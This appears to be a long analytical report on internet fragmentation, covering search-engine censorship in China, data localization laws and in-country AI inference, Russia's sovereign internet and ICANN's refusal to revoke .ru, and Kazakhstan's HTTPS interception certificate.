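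Other evidence fits less well with the idea that rivalry pushed every company down to the level of the strictest censor. Google.cn found twice as many of the tested sites as Yahoo China. Disclosure also improved. Google introduced notices of removed results in January 2006, MSN used them as well, and Yahoo China added one in July, after a congressional hearing and much public criticism. Yahoo China's notice was less useful than Google's because it appeared on every page, whether or not anything was missing. In 2010, Index on Censorship quoted a commentator who credited Google's openness with changing how other search engines in China behaved. After criticism for removing words such as "democracy" from blog titles, Microsoft also made some effort to censor less, though Human Rights Watch could not tell how much had changed.

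Google's concessions did not grow steadily either. It refused to censor its results in 2002, agreed to in 2006, withdrew in 2010, and dropped a plan to return in 2019. LinkedIn is better evidence of rising demands, since it named them as a reason for leaving. In both cases the pressure came mostly from the state. Baidu's lead hurt Google because the border filters made Google slow, and without them Google could have competed on the quality of its results. Rivals mattered because they gave users an alternative, so the government lost little when a foreign company left.

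In 2006 Schrage told Congress that Google was working with others on common guidelines for countries that restrict information, and Human Rights Watch reported that academics and campaign groups were helping to draft a code. This work led to the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in October 2008 with human rights organisations, academics and investors. Member companies promise to protect users' freedom of expression and privacy when governments make demands. They should ask for demands in writing, read them narrowly, consider challenging those that conflict with international human rights standards, and tell users what they have removed where the law allows it. They should also assess the risks before entering a market, and they accept periodic review by independent assessors.

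The code does not forbid a company to work in a country that censors. Membership is voluntary, and a company that breaks its promises risks its reputation and its place in the group, but not a fine. Google was a member while it worked on Dragonfly, and Microsoft was a member while LinkedIn, which it had bought in 2016, filtered its Chinese service. Chinese search companies did not join, so a member that refused to censor could still lose users to a competitor that complied. Human Rights Watch had foreseen part of this problem and wanted legislation behind any voluntary code, partly because it thought the Chinese government would find it harder to punish one company if all of them had to follow the same rules.

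### Whether a filter alone divides people

A filter keeps people apart only if they would otherwise have read what it blocks. In *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?*, Taneja and Wu (2013) used comScore data to measure how many visitors the world's 1,000 most visited websites shared with one another. The sites grouped by language and geography, and the Chinese group was about as isolated as the others. Zuckerman (2013), in *WeChat learning from the Chinese internet*, notes from an early version of the study that the Turkish, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian and Polish groups were all less central to the network of shared audiences than the Chinese one, although neither Italy nor Poland has anything like the Great Firewall.

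Taneja and Wu concluded that people mostly visit sites close to their own culture, and that Chinese users would not change their habits much if the government lifted the block. Their later findings are consistent with this. In *Reimagining Internet Geographies*, Wu and Taneja (2015) mapped the 1,000 most popular sites at three points in time and found that online regional cultures associated with the global South had grown considerably.

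Their comparison can't show what Chinese users would have read without the firewall. Taneja and Wu point out that blocking foreign sites helped the Chinese equivalents of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to grow, and may have shaped users' tastes by limiting what they knew about. Some of the preference for Chinese sites is therefore probably a result of the blocking. The comparison also covers only the 1,000 largest sites, which leaves out most small ones, and a dissident newspaper can matter politically with very few readers. Groups of sites that are equally separate can differ in how free their content is. A Pole who reads only Polish sites can still find the opposition's case there, while a reader of Chinese sites sees what licensed companies have left up. Chinese sites are still far from uniform. Taneja and Wu cite research by King, Pan and Roberts, who found that censors of Chinese microblogs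 mostly removed posts that might mobilise people and often tolerated complaints about the government.

Taneja and Wu also cite a 20-country survey in which 89 percent of Chinese users agreed that they had full access to all the information on the internet, compared with a global average of 85 percent. They take this as a sign that people overestimate how much the firewall coerces its users. But it could just as easily mean that users don't notice the blocking, since a blocked page looks like a technical fault.

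In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) report an experiment that can separate a lack of interest in uncensored information from a lack of access to it. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and tracked their reading, beliefs and plans over 18 months. There were 1,800 participants, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. But students who were temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading blocked sites after the incentives ended, so their earlier indifference was not fixed.

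The reading changed what the students thought. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, 13.7 percent more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring, and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. These are relative increases, so the absolute changes depend on how many students knew or planned such things to begin with. The students also became more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of its government, but they told other people only a little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model, which suggested that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. In a summary by the American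 Economic Association (2019), Yang gave the practical lesson: "We need to tell people where to look."

Students at Beijing universities are young and unusually well educated, and other people might respond differently. But a 2005 survey in five Chinese cities, cited by Human Rights Watch, found a similar gap between access and interest. Among the internet users surveyed, 71.2 percent said they never used proxy servers to get round the filters, and only 3.1 percent used them often or frequently. Yet only 12 percent thought it was a good idea for the government to control political content online.

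Removing a filter would not by itself give people in China and elsewhere the same information, because language and habit would still keep most of them on different sites. But the filter keeps demand for blocked information low, since few people look for what they have never come across, and the experiment found that coming across it can change their views. A newspaper reaches only people who go to it, whereas a chatbot can mention or omit the same events when answering people who weren't looking for political news. If AI systems come to differ by country, the differences could therefore affect what people know more than website blocking did, though neither study tested anything like a chatbot.

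## Data localization: from Russia's 2015 law to AI processed in India

In November 2016, Russia blocked LinkedIn for storing its Russian members' personal data abroad, which violated a data localization law that had taken effect the year before. LinkedIn was filtering posts for its users in China at the time, but the Russian block was unrelated to posts. Other governments have written similar laws, and AI companies now face the same demand. These laws govern where data is stored and processed, so it is far from obvious that they change what a chatbot answers.

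### What the laws require

A government can regulate where data is stored or where it is processed, as when a bank's computers check a payment for fraud. In *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, a study for the OECD, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) group the laws by how freely they let data leave the country. The mildest require only a local copy. A British company may keep its accounts abroad as long as a copy stays in the United Kingdom. Other laws require local storage and processing but allow transfers on stated conditions, as Australia does when a patient or doctor needs an electronic health record overseas. The strictest forbid transfers or leave each one to an official's discretion. Under a 2019 Indonesian regulation, companies must manage, process and store data in Indonesia unless the country lacks the storage technology.

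Governments usually justify these laws by citing privacy, regulators' access to records, national security, the safety of critical systems, or the growth of domestic industry. None of these reasons concerns what citizens may read. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may conceal another reason, for instance by presenting protection for local firms as cybersecurity. A government that cites national security may also mean that its security services want to read the data.

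### Russia's law and LinkedIn

Russia passed its data localization law in July 2014, and it took effect on 1 September 2015. A company that collects personal data from Russian citizens must record and store it in databases inside Russia. At first, the authorities let companies send copies abroad under the ordinary rules on transfers. Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, dates the regime to 2016, the start date parliament originally set before bringing it forward by a year.

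LinkedIn had several million members in Russia but no office or servers there. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, sued it in Moscow, and in August 2016 a district court found that it had broken the law. The court also objected that LinkedIn collected non-members' data without their consent. LinkedIn lost its appeal on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered Russian internet providers to block the site. In January 2017 Apple and Google removed the LinkedIn app from their Russian stores.

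The Russian courts treated LinkedIn as a service aimed at Russia because it had a Russian-language version and could carry advertising in Russian. Judge Gomez had reasoned similarly about Yahoo's French banners. But Yahoo had to hide only some auctions from French visitors, whereas Russian users lost access to all of LinkedIn, including content no Russian official had objected to.

Russia blocked LinkedIn but was more lenient with Facebook and Twitter, which had also failed to move their data. In February 2020 a Moscow court fined each of them four million roubles, a trivial sum for either. Both sites stayed reachable until 2022, when Russia blocked them over other disputes after its invasion of Ukraine. LinkedIn was much less popular in Russia than Facebook, so blocking it carried little risk for the government and may have served as a warning to other companies. Officials could use the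 law against nearly any foreign site, and they enforced it selectively.

### How many such laws there are

In the most careful count, Del Giovane and colleagues at the OECD included only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically, gathered from policy databases and an earlier published list. They found 96 measures in force in 40 countries by early 2023, about half of them introduced since 2015. An earlier round of the same work counted 92 measures in 39 countries by 2021, according to techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures*. More than two-thirds of the 96 measures combined local storage with a ban on transfers, including about nine in ten of those outside the OECD and about a third of those inside it.

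Counts of data localization measures vary with the definition. *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), published by ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns against such rules, counts 67 measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. The 2021 total is about 50% higher than the OECD's for the same year, largely because ITIF includes transfer restrictions that lead companies to keep data in the country without explicitly requiring it.

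The latest count is from April 2025, but it can't extend either series. In *Geopolitical Tensions in Digital Policy*, Giardini and Bossard (2025) found 81 "developments" on data localization in the Digital Policy Alert database, 64 of them adopted or in force. Russia had the most, with 14, followed by India with 12, China with 8 and Turkey with 7. A development can be a law, a guideline or a single enforcement action, so one law may appear several times, and the figure of 64 doesn't mean that the number of laws has fallen since 2023.

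*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD and WTO, 2025) states that the number of measures kept rising up to 2024, but its evidence is the 2023 study, whose count stopped in early 2023. Geist found that references to cloud services and data localization in the US government's annual list of trade barriers rose by roughly half between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and that the new edition names more than 30 countries. The list covers measures the US government objects to, so some of the rise reflects American policy. The number of laws has probably grown since 2023, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

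The economic effect of these laws depends more on their form than on their number. The OECD and WTO simulated what would happen if every country adopted the same rule. Requiring local storage while still allowing transfers would cut world GDP by less than 0.1 percent. A rule that also banned transfers, but applied only to finance, telecommunications and computer services, would cut it by 0.5 percent, and a ban on all data flows would cut it by 4.5 percent. These simulations suggest that many governments could require local storage without doing much to separate their economies, as long as they still allowed transfers.

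### Running a foreign model inside the country

A rule on processing affects a chatbot more than a rule on storage does, because a chatbot must process a prompt to answer it. The provider's servers check the user's account and pass the prompt to specialised chips called GPUs, which hold the model's parameters and compute the response in a step called inference.

OpenAI began with storage, announcing in *Introducing data residency in Europe* (February 2025) that business customers could have their content stored in Europe. It extended the offer to India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea in May. A customer could then keep its chat history in India while chips elsewhere computed the answers. From January 2026, some business customers could also choose to have inference done in the United States or Europe.

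OpenAI next offered local processing in the United Arab Emirates, by August 2026. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that the offer was open to eligible companies, public bodies and educational institutions, and that localization requirements were spreading through the country's government, health care and finance sectors. On 12 November OpenAI announced the same for India, for one model, GPT-6 Luna. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) describes text-based work such as summarising documents and drafting responses. The India offer covered the company's application programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends requests to a model.

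Indian companies already had another way to do this. On 18 August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud service would run two other OpenAI models in India and send requests only to data centres there, such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

India created demand for AI processed in the country without an AI law. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires companies to keep payment data on servers in India, and this rule began to affect AI when banks and payment firms wanted to put their records into a model. OpenAI said some businesses had held back from using AI for important work because the information had to be processed in India.

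OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* states that prompts, uploaded files, conversations and the model's outputs are stored in the region, and that the GPU computation on them happens there. Other data and processing may be handled elsewhere, including billing information, logins, the routing of requests and the extraction of text from uploaded PDFs. If a user's question triggers a web search, the search company handles that part under its own terms. The standard offer is therefore not enough for a customer who needs every step to stay in the country.

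Where the model runs does not change its behaviour. To compute answers in Mumbai, OpenAI has to put a copy of the model's parameters on machines in India, but those parameters were trained elsewhere. The prompts processed there don't gradually change the model either, because OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API since March 2023 unless the customer agrees. If OpenAI gives the copies in Mumbai and Frankfurt the same instructions, GPT-6 Luna should answer a question about Kashmir the same way in both places, apart from ordinary randomness.

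Location did affect answers indirectly in the Emirates, because it limited which models customers could use. At the end of August 2026, customers who wanted in-country processing could use only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. By late October they could use GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI was by then offering newer models for processing in Europe. An older model may well answer a political question differently. Any such difference would be a side effect of OpenAI's rollout and would disappear when the newer model arrived.

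These offers also do not reach most of the people the forecast is about. OpenAI had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India by February 2026, and the November offer did not cover ChatGPT. Someone in Chennai who asks ChatGPT about religion or an election uses the same service as before.

### Whether local servers give a state a hold over answers

Location could still matter for values if it helps a government put pressure on the provider. A company with machines and staff in a country has something to lose there, including equipment the police can seize. Yahoo's handover of Chinese users' data to the authorities supports this. Some recent rules link local presence to government control more openly. In 2023 Russia required foreign hosting and cloud companies to register with the tax service, open local offices and bank accounts, and identify their clients. Geist notes that Saudi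 Arabia's regulator has broad powers to make cloud providers install and maintain government filtering software.

Local storage could also affect what people ask. Someone who believes that the security services can read prompts stored in the country may avoid a political question even if the chatbot would answer it honestly. This problem is more serious with chatbots than with search engines because people often explain to a chatbot in full why they want to know something.

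States can put pressure even on companies without local servers, as Russia did with LinkedIn and France did with Yahoo. Del Giovane and colleagues describe how Denmark dropped its local storage rule for company accounts in 2015 and instead required firms to give the authorities access to the accounts wherever they kept them. Similarly, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities compel American technology companies to disclose data they hold in any country, which is one reason Canada and others want providers that foreign laws cannot reach. An American company's server in Mumbai therefore gives India some power over the company but doesn't remove the US government's power over it. If the US government ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, as it ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, running it on chips in India would not keep it available there.

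A local data centre gives a state even less direct control over a model's answers. By seizing the machines, the state might get a copy of the parameters and retrain the model, but it can already download open-weight models for free. To change the answers that OpenAI's customers receive, it needs OpenAI to change the instructions, the filter or the training, which OpenAI can do from California. The planned version of ChatGPT for the Emirates does not depend on servers in Abu Dhabi either. Large investments are a more plausible source of pressure. OpenAI is building a one-gigawatt computing centre in the Emirates with G42 and other partners, and having that much at stake would make it harder for the company to refuse a demand about content. So far this is a reason to expect pressure, but not evidence that a provider has given in to it.

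### Whether divided data would produce divided models

In a February 2026 brief for the Policy Center for the New South, Hung Tran warns of antagonistic models trained on nationally separate data. He thinks Europe's privacy rules could cause this separation, as could China's control of information. People who relied on those models would trust other countries less, and in military command a biased analysis could lead to unintended escalation. He doesn't think developers could solve the problem by cleaning the data, because governments would have put the differences there on purpose.

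Tran reports no test of a model, and the data covered by localization laws is mostly the wrong kind for his argument. In the OECD's count, 63 percent of measures apply to personal data, business records, financial data, public-sector data or telecommunications data. A law that keeps bank records in the country does not stop a developer abroad from copying public writing. Tran's examples from India have the same problem. Payment records there help train systems for credit scoring and fraud detection, and medical records could support systems that predict and diagnose illness. Such systems may work better for Indians than foreign ones do, but their outputs don't address questions of value such as immigration or capital punishment.

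His argument is stronger where governments control what people may publish. In China, censored Chinese-language text could teach a model a narrower account of politics. Censorship could have this effect even if China let every company send its data abroad. Developers elsewhere can also train on Chinese text, and Bhatia and colleagues found that foreign datasets can shift a Chinese model's answers.

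Tran also writes that countries unable to build their own models will depend on foreign ones that reflect other people's data. Processing data within the country does not change that. It may even work against the forecast, because an Indian bank that had to choose between a domestic model and none can now use the one OpenAI sells in Europe. Data localization should therefore count as evidence that governments want control over AI companies, but as evidence of divided values only where a government uses that control to change the model's output.

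## The domain name system: why the core of the internet stayed shared

Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016, but Russian networks kept using the same names and addresses as networks everywhere else. Chinese networks behind the Great Firewall also kept using them. Neither country has left the domain name system, though Ukraine once asked the system's administrators to expel Russia, and Russia has built much of what it would need to leave.

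### How a name becomes an address

When someone types hrw.org into a browser, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a lookup service that their internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it starts at the top of the directory, which engineers call the root. The root lists only the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org, .com or .ru. The resolver then queries the .org servers, which refer it to the server for hrw.org. That server supplies the numerical address.

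The root file is small, but it has to be the same everywhere. If two versions listed different servers for .org, the same link could open two different websites, and an email could reach the wrong person.

ICANN manages the contents of that file. Twelve independent organisations run the 13 root servers that publish it, with copies in many countries. An operator in each country runs that country's domain ending, and the operator for .ru is a non-profit with ties to the Russian state. Regional registries record who holds which numerical addresses. Europe's is RIPE NCC, a membership organisation in Amsterdam.

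None of these bodies can force a network to do anything. An operator in Brazil uses ICANN's root because everyone else does, and consults the address registries because their records are reliable. The arrangement depends on trust, so the events of 2022 alarmed the people who run it.

### Ukraine's request and the two refusals

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking the domain endings .ru, .su and .рф, helping to cancel the certificates that let browsers check whether sites using them are genuine, and shutting down four root server machines in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. He separately asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the IP addresses of all its Russian members. He argued that Russian propaganda websites had made the invasion possible and that attacks from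 Russia were stopping Ukraine's government and citizens from communicating.

If ICANN had deleted the line for .ru, resolvers around the world would soon have reported that no such ending existed. Sites using .ru would have become unreachable by name, and email to them would have failed. The effect inside Russia would probably have been smaller, because since January 2021 the government had required providers to use a national copy of the directory, built for this situation. Foreigners would have lost access to .ru sites while many Russians kept reading state media. RT, the state broadcaster aimed at foreigners, uses a .com address.

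Göran Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Neylon, 2022) quotes much of his letter. Marby wrote that ICANN's work on country endings mostly involves checking requests from authorised parties in the country concerned. Its agreed policies do not let it disconnect an ending on its own initiative, and he warned that acting on one country's request about another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. Independent operators maintain the root servers, and other companies issue the certificates. He also wrote that ICANN stays neutral and does not impose sanctions "regardless of the provocations".

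ICANN could not have cancelled a certificate, but it does keep the contents of the root, so it refused to remove .ru because of its rules, not because of a technical obstacle. Mueller defended these rules in CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022). He argued that if two officials could delete a country's domain because of a war, ICANN's policymaking procedures would be dead, and others would use the same power for censorship or copyright enforcement. He thought it would be better to ask whether Russia's misuse of .ru could justify transferring it to a new operator. That would probably need new rules, and he expected operators in other countries to resist any that might one day threaten them.

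ICANN's rules allow it to retire a domain ending. In 2025 ICANN announced plans to retire .su, the ending of the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991.

RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that Dutch law and its community's policies gave it no mandate to act alone, and that nobody should use address records to enforce political outcomes. He also explained that the registry is only a record that operators consult when deciding how to route traffic, so deleting Russian entries would probably have had no immediate effect on traffic in Russia. But it would have made it harder for everyone else, including Ukrainian operators who wanted to block Russian attacks, to tell where traffic came from. Holen promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if the war kept them from paying their bills.

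Both organisations also had an interest in refusing, because neutrality helped them keep their roles. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, describes a fear that agreeing would have encouraged dictatorships to build separate networks and revived calls to hand ICANN's work to a United Nations body. This interest doesn't make their reasons for refusing less sound.

Others applied some of the pressure Fedorov wanted. Murphy (2022) reported in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* that several domain name sellers, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, had announced what amounted to commercial sanctions against Russia. Thirty-six technology policy specialists, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a list of sanctioned names and addresses for networks to block. Mueller had similarly pointed out that Ukrainian networks could already refuse any Russian traffic they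 chose.

Website certificates are a useful comparison because their shared system did split slightly. According to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), some of the companies that issue certificates stopped serving Russian websites to comply with Western sanctions. Russia then created its own issuing authorities. Of the commonly used browsers, only the Russian Yandex and Atom trust them, so people visiting a site that has only a Russian certificate must use one of those browsers or set their own to trust it. The registries did not withdraw during the same war, but their neutrality has limits because RIPE NCC is in the Netherlands and must obey EU sanctions law.

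### What Russia did with its sovereign internet law

Russia had been preparing for expulsion for three years. President Vladimir Putin signed the sovereign internet law in May 2019, and its supporters in parliament called it insurance in case another country cut Russia off. According to Asia-Plus' *Putin signs internet isolation bill into law* (2019), the law provided for a national domain name system, a centre to control traffic routing, equipment that internet providers would have to install, and regular drills to test whether the Russian internet could run in isolation.

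The equipment has mattered most. It inspects the contents of traffic on a provider's network and can slow, block or reroute that traffic. Before the law, each provider was responsible for blocking the sites on a public list. Now the regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block sites centrally, including sites that are on no list. In March 2021 it slowed Twitter, the first time the authorities acknowledged using the equipment for censorship. The authorities blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram in March 2022 and have throttled YouTube since July 2024. By August 2023 the equipment covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border connections, according to Roskomnadzor's head.

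The authorities have also held at least seven isolation drills since December 2019, but have not published the results. During a drill in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign websites, and most virtual private networks (VPNs) stopped working. Some people could not order a taxi through Yandex, a Russian app. Domestic services may depend on foreign connections in ways their owners haven't traced.

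The national directory came closer to dividing the core. In February 2026 the Russian monitoring project Na Svyazi checked 50 websites and found that 13 had no entry in it. They included YouTube, WhatsApp, Facebook and The Moscow Times, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). People whose provider used the national directory got an error message saying that the site's name did not exist. The Insider's *Russia uses new website blocking method* reports that the same sites still worked through other lookup services. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, says such a directory fragments the global system at its base.

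That seems right in principle, though the division so far is small. The missing names were deleted from a copy that otherwise follows the global directory. Re: Russia, an analysis website, points out that the system would also let Roskomnadzor substitute addresses, so that youtube.com opened a different site in Russia. Many such substitutions would make the directory a separate one, but the reported cases are all deletions, which amount to another way of filtering.

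Russia has gone furthest with mobile phones. When the authorities restrict mobile internet, usually citing drone attacks, phones can reach only an approved "white list" of services. By April 2026 the list had more than 500 Russian entries, including government sites, Yandex, shops and the national payment system. Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reports that a map by the VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. The digital ministry announced that mobile phones in central Moscow would have access only to white-list services from 27 to 29 October, during two summits, while home internet would work as normal. UNN's *Due to Putin's summit with foreign leaders in Moscow* (2026) reports that a shutdown there in March lasted more than two weeks and cost businesses up to a billion roubles a day. The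 exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a company that sells ways round the blocks and from a Ukrainian news agency.

White lists also show how hard it is to separate a country from a network it shares. Many websites use the same hosting companies and therefore the same numerical addresses, so when officials approve one site's address, they can also let in other sites that share it, including VPNs and online casinos. *Минцифры просит операторов CDN и хостеров вынести IP-адреса «белых списков»* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Хакер, reports that the ministry asked hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses. The ministry has also considered limiting how much foreign traffic each person may use. In UA.NEWS's *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic*, industry analyst Leonid Konik says it is extremely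 difficult to tell foreign traffic from domestic traffic in real time because data often crosses other countries on its way.

A government decree that took effect on 1 March 2026 lets officials isolate or reroute Russian traffic if they see a threat. When it appeared, a senior member of parliament insisted that there were no plans to disconnect (The Moscow Times, *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected*, 2025). Russia's spending fits that statement. It plans to raise the capacity of its filtering equipment to 954 terabits per second by 2030 (Jamestown, *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*), and a country about to leave the global network would have much less foreign traffic to filter. But using the shared protocols does very little good for someone whose phone is limited to 500 approved services.

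### New IP

China's best-known challenge to the core was an engineering proposal called New IP. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and several Chinese partners submitted it in 2019 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. They argued that the existing protocols would not suit future uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls, which need guaranteed speeds. Critics feared that the design would give network operators, and the states behind them, more control over who could connect.

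The choice of forum mattered as much as the design, because the ITU's members are governments, whereas the Internet Engineering Task Force is open to any engineer. The Task Force answered that it saw no need for a replacement and that its own protocols could be extended. The ITU did not adopt New IP as a standard. Its approval would not have been enough, since a new protocol is of little use until networks elsewhere run it too. China could have ordered its own operators to install New IP, but it would then have needed translation equipment at the border to reach everyone else.

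### Why the core held

Mueller dates the internet protocol's victory over its competitors to the early 1990s and thinks that network effects have kept it dominant ever since. To illustrate these effects, suppose 100 networks use the same protocols, so that any two can exchange data. They have 4,950 possible links, given by the formula n(n−1)/2. If ten networks leave and set up an incompatible system, the 90 that remain have 4,005 links among themselves and the ten have 45. The other 900 links, one for each pairing of a network that left with one that stayed, are lost.

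Both sides lose the same 900 links, but the leavers lose a much larger share of their connections. Each leaver could reach 99 other networks before and can now reach nine, a loss of 91 percent. Each network that stayed loses ten of its 99 connections, or about 10 percent.

Network effects deter a large bloc less. If 50 of the 100 networks left together, 2,500 links would disappear, but each network would lose 50 partners whether it left or stayed. The example also treats all links as equally valuable, although Taneja and Wu found that people mostly visit sites close to their own culture. Suppose ten networks leave, and a link inside their group is worth ten links outside it. Each leaver then keeps nine links worth 90 and loses 90 links worth 90, so it loses half the value of its links instead of 91 percent. Network effects therefore deter large countries with their own search engines, shops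 and social networks the least. These include China and Russia, which also have the strongest political reasons to leave.

Governments stayed in the shared domain name system partly because they could get most of what they wanted by filtering. A filter lets a government block YouTube and keep the traffic it needs. In Russia that includes updates for Android and Apple phones, app stores and online games, all of which depend on foreign connections. China's 2010 white paper did not argue for leaving either. Network effects made leaving more damaging, and filtering removed most of the reason to leave. I find the two explanations more convincing together than either alone, since small countries that barely filter have stayed as well.

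Neither explanation covers 2022, when the question was whether others would push Russia out. In the example, if ten networks are expelled, each of the remaining 90 loses only a tenth of its partners, which angry governments might well accept. But governments could not expel Russia, because the decision did not belong to them.

The US government set up ICANN in 1998 to replace an informal arrangement run by researchers, but the Department of Commerce kept oversight of it. *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with Mueller about what followed. Other governments complained that Washington praised private management of the internet while keeping a special power over it. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance made that position harder to defend. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight, and did so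 in 2016, after ICANN had rewritten its bylaws to make itself more accountable. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, American opponents of the move had argued that US control protected the internet from China, Russia and Iran.

Mueller counts ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request over Russia as evidence that independence worked. Independence probably helped, because under the old arrangement Ukraine could have taken its request to the US government, an ally. But the core also stayed whole during the 18 years of American oversight, so independence can't be the main reason it survived. ICANN's independence is also not secure. SpaceDaily reported that some proposals at the United Nations in late 2025 would have taken the management of internet addresses away from ICANN, though its head, Kurtis Lindqvist, told AFP that he expected them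 to fail.

All of this was easier because the core doesn't deal with content. The root's entry for .ru identifies the servers responsible for that ending and contains nothing about what Russian websites publish. Countries can therefore share the root without agreeing about Nazi memorabilia or the Tiananmen killings. This also let Marby and Holen refuse without having to judge Russian propaganda or defend it.

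### Which explanations carry over to AI

AI has no equivalent of the root, as Mark Datysgeld pointed out in a February 2026 comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Everyone needs a single root for names to work everywhere, and that gives whoever runs it power. When someone retrains an open-weight model, nobody else's model stops working. He expects governments to act on the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and legal compliance, but doubts that any of these controls will be strong enough to stop people from getting around them. The lack of a root removes an obstacle to nationally divided values, because a country that retrains a model to its own taste loses none of the 900 links.

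Countries do have a reason to share interfaces between AI tools. Vinton Cerf compared two new standards with the internet's protocols at a 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025). The Model Context Protocol gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets AI agents from different companies pass work to one another. Connecting ten assistants to 100 tools one pair at a time takes 1,000 connectors. With a common standard, each assistant and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110. Every new tool then works with every assistant, so a country that insisted on its own interface would cut its developers off from everyone else's tools.

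These standards don't determine what the assistants will say. A Chinese agent and a French one could book a flight together through the same protocol and still give opposite accounts of Taiwan's status. Common interfaces may even help governments that want national models. If a ministry's software connects to its AI model through a standard interface, the ministry can replace a foreign model with a domestic one without rebuilding the rest of the software.

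An AI model also can't avoid dealing with content as the root does, because its purpose is to produce content. Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's internet steering committee, told the same session that AI systems are inherently non-neutral, so the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike may not apply to them. Sandrine Elmi Hersi of the French telecommunications regulator worried about the loss of diversity when a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine would have offered hundreds of pages. A body that set common values for AI would have to choose what goes into that answer, and ICANN survived by avoiding that kind of judgement.

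Mueller still thinks ICANN offers a lesson for AI. He warns that states will weaponize AI or use it for surveillance, and suggests looking at industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies. His case is more persuasive for interface standards than for values. ICANN had the narrow job of maintaining records that everyone needed. AI developers are more like the certificate companies, which had to obey national law, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models.

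It is also unclear who would want such a body. William Drake, who co-wrote the World Economic Forum paper on fragmentation, told the session that nobody should assume there is demand for international AI governance just because the technology and its problems exist. Alejandro Pisanty, another participant, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves. Internet companies have occasionally done this without a network effect forcing them to. Browser makers, for example, jointly refused to trust Kazakhstan's interception certificate.

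## Kazakhstan's interception certificate: a joint refusal by browser makers

In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan began texting customers to tell them to install a "security certificate" on all their phones, tablets and laptops. The certificate would let the government read what people sent to Google, Facebook and other encrypted sites. Five weeks later Google, Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, stopped their browsers from accepting it, even for people who had installed it.

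### How a browser decides which websites to trust

A browser encrypts what it sends to most websites so that only the site can read it. Encryption doesn't help if the site is an impostor, so the site first has to prove its identity. It sends a certificate, a small file that ties its name to an encryption key, and a company called a certificate authority signs the file to vouch for it. Each browser relies on a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, and it checks those signatures using the root certificate listed for each authority.

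Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* explains that an authority on Firefox's list may issue a certificate for facebook.com only to someone who controls that name. But such an authority can usually sign for any site, so one careless or dishonest authority puts everyone at risk. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, recall that in 2011 an attacker broke into the authority DigiNotar and made a false certificate for Google's sites, which an Iranian internet provider then used to intercept its customers' connections.

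Users who installed Kazakhstan's root certificate made their devices trust website certificates signed by the state. When one of them opened facebook.com, the request could pass through equipment on the network of Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider. The equipment responded in Facebook's place with a certificate it had just made. The browser accepted the certificate and showed the usual lock symbol because the signature traced back to the state's root. The equipment could then decrypt whatever the user sent, including passwords, and forward it to the real Facebook over a second encrypted connection.

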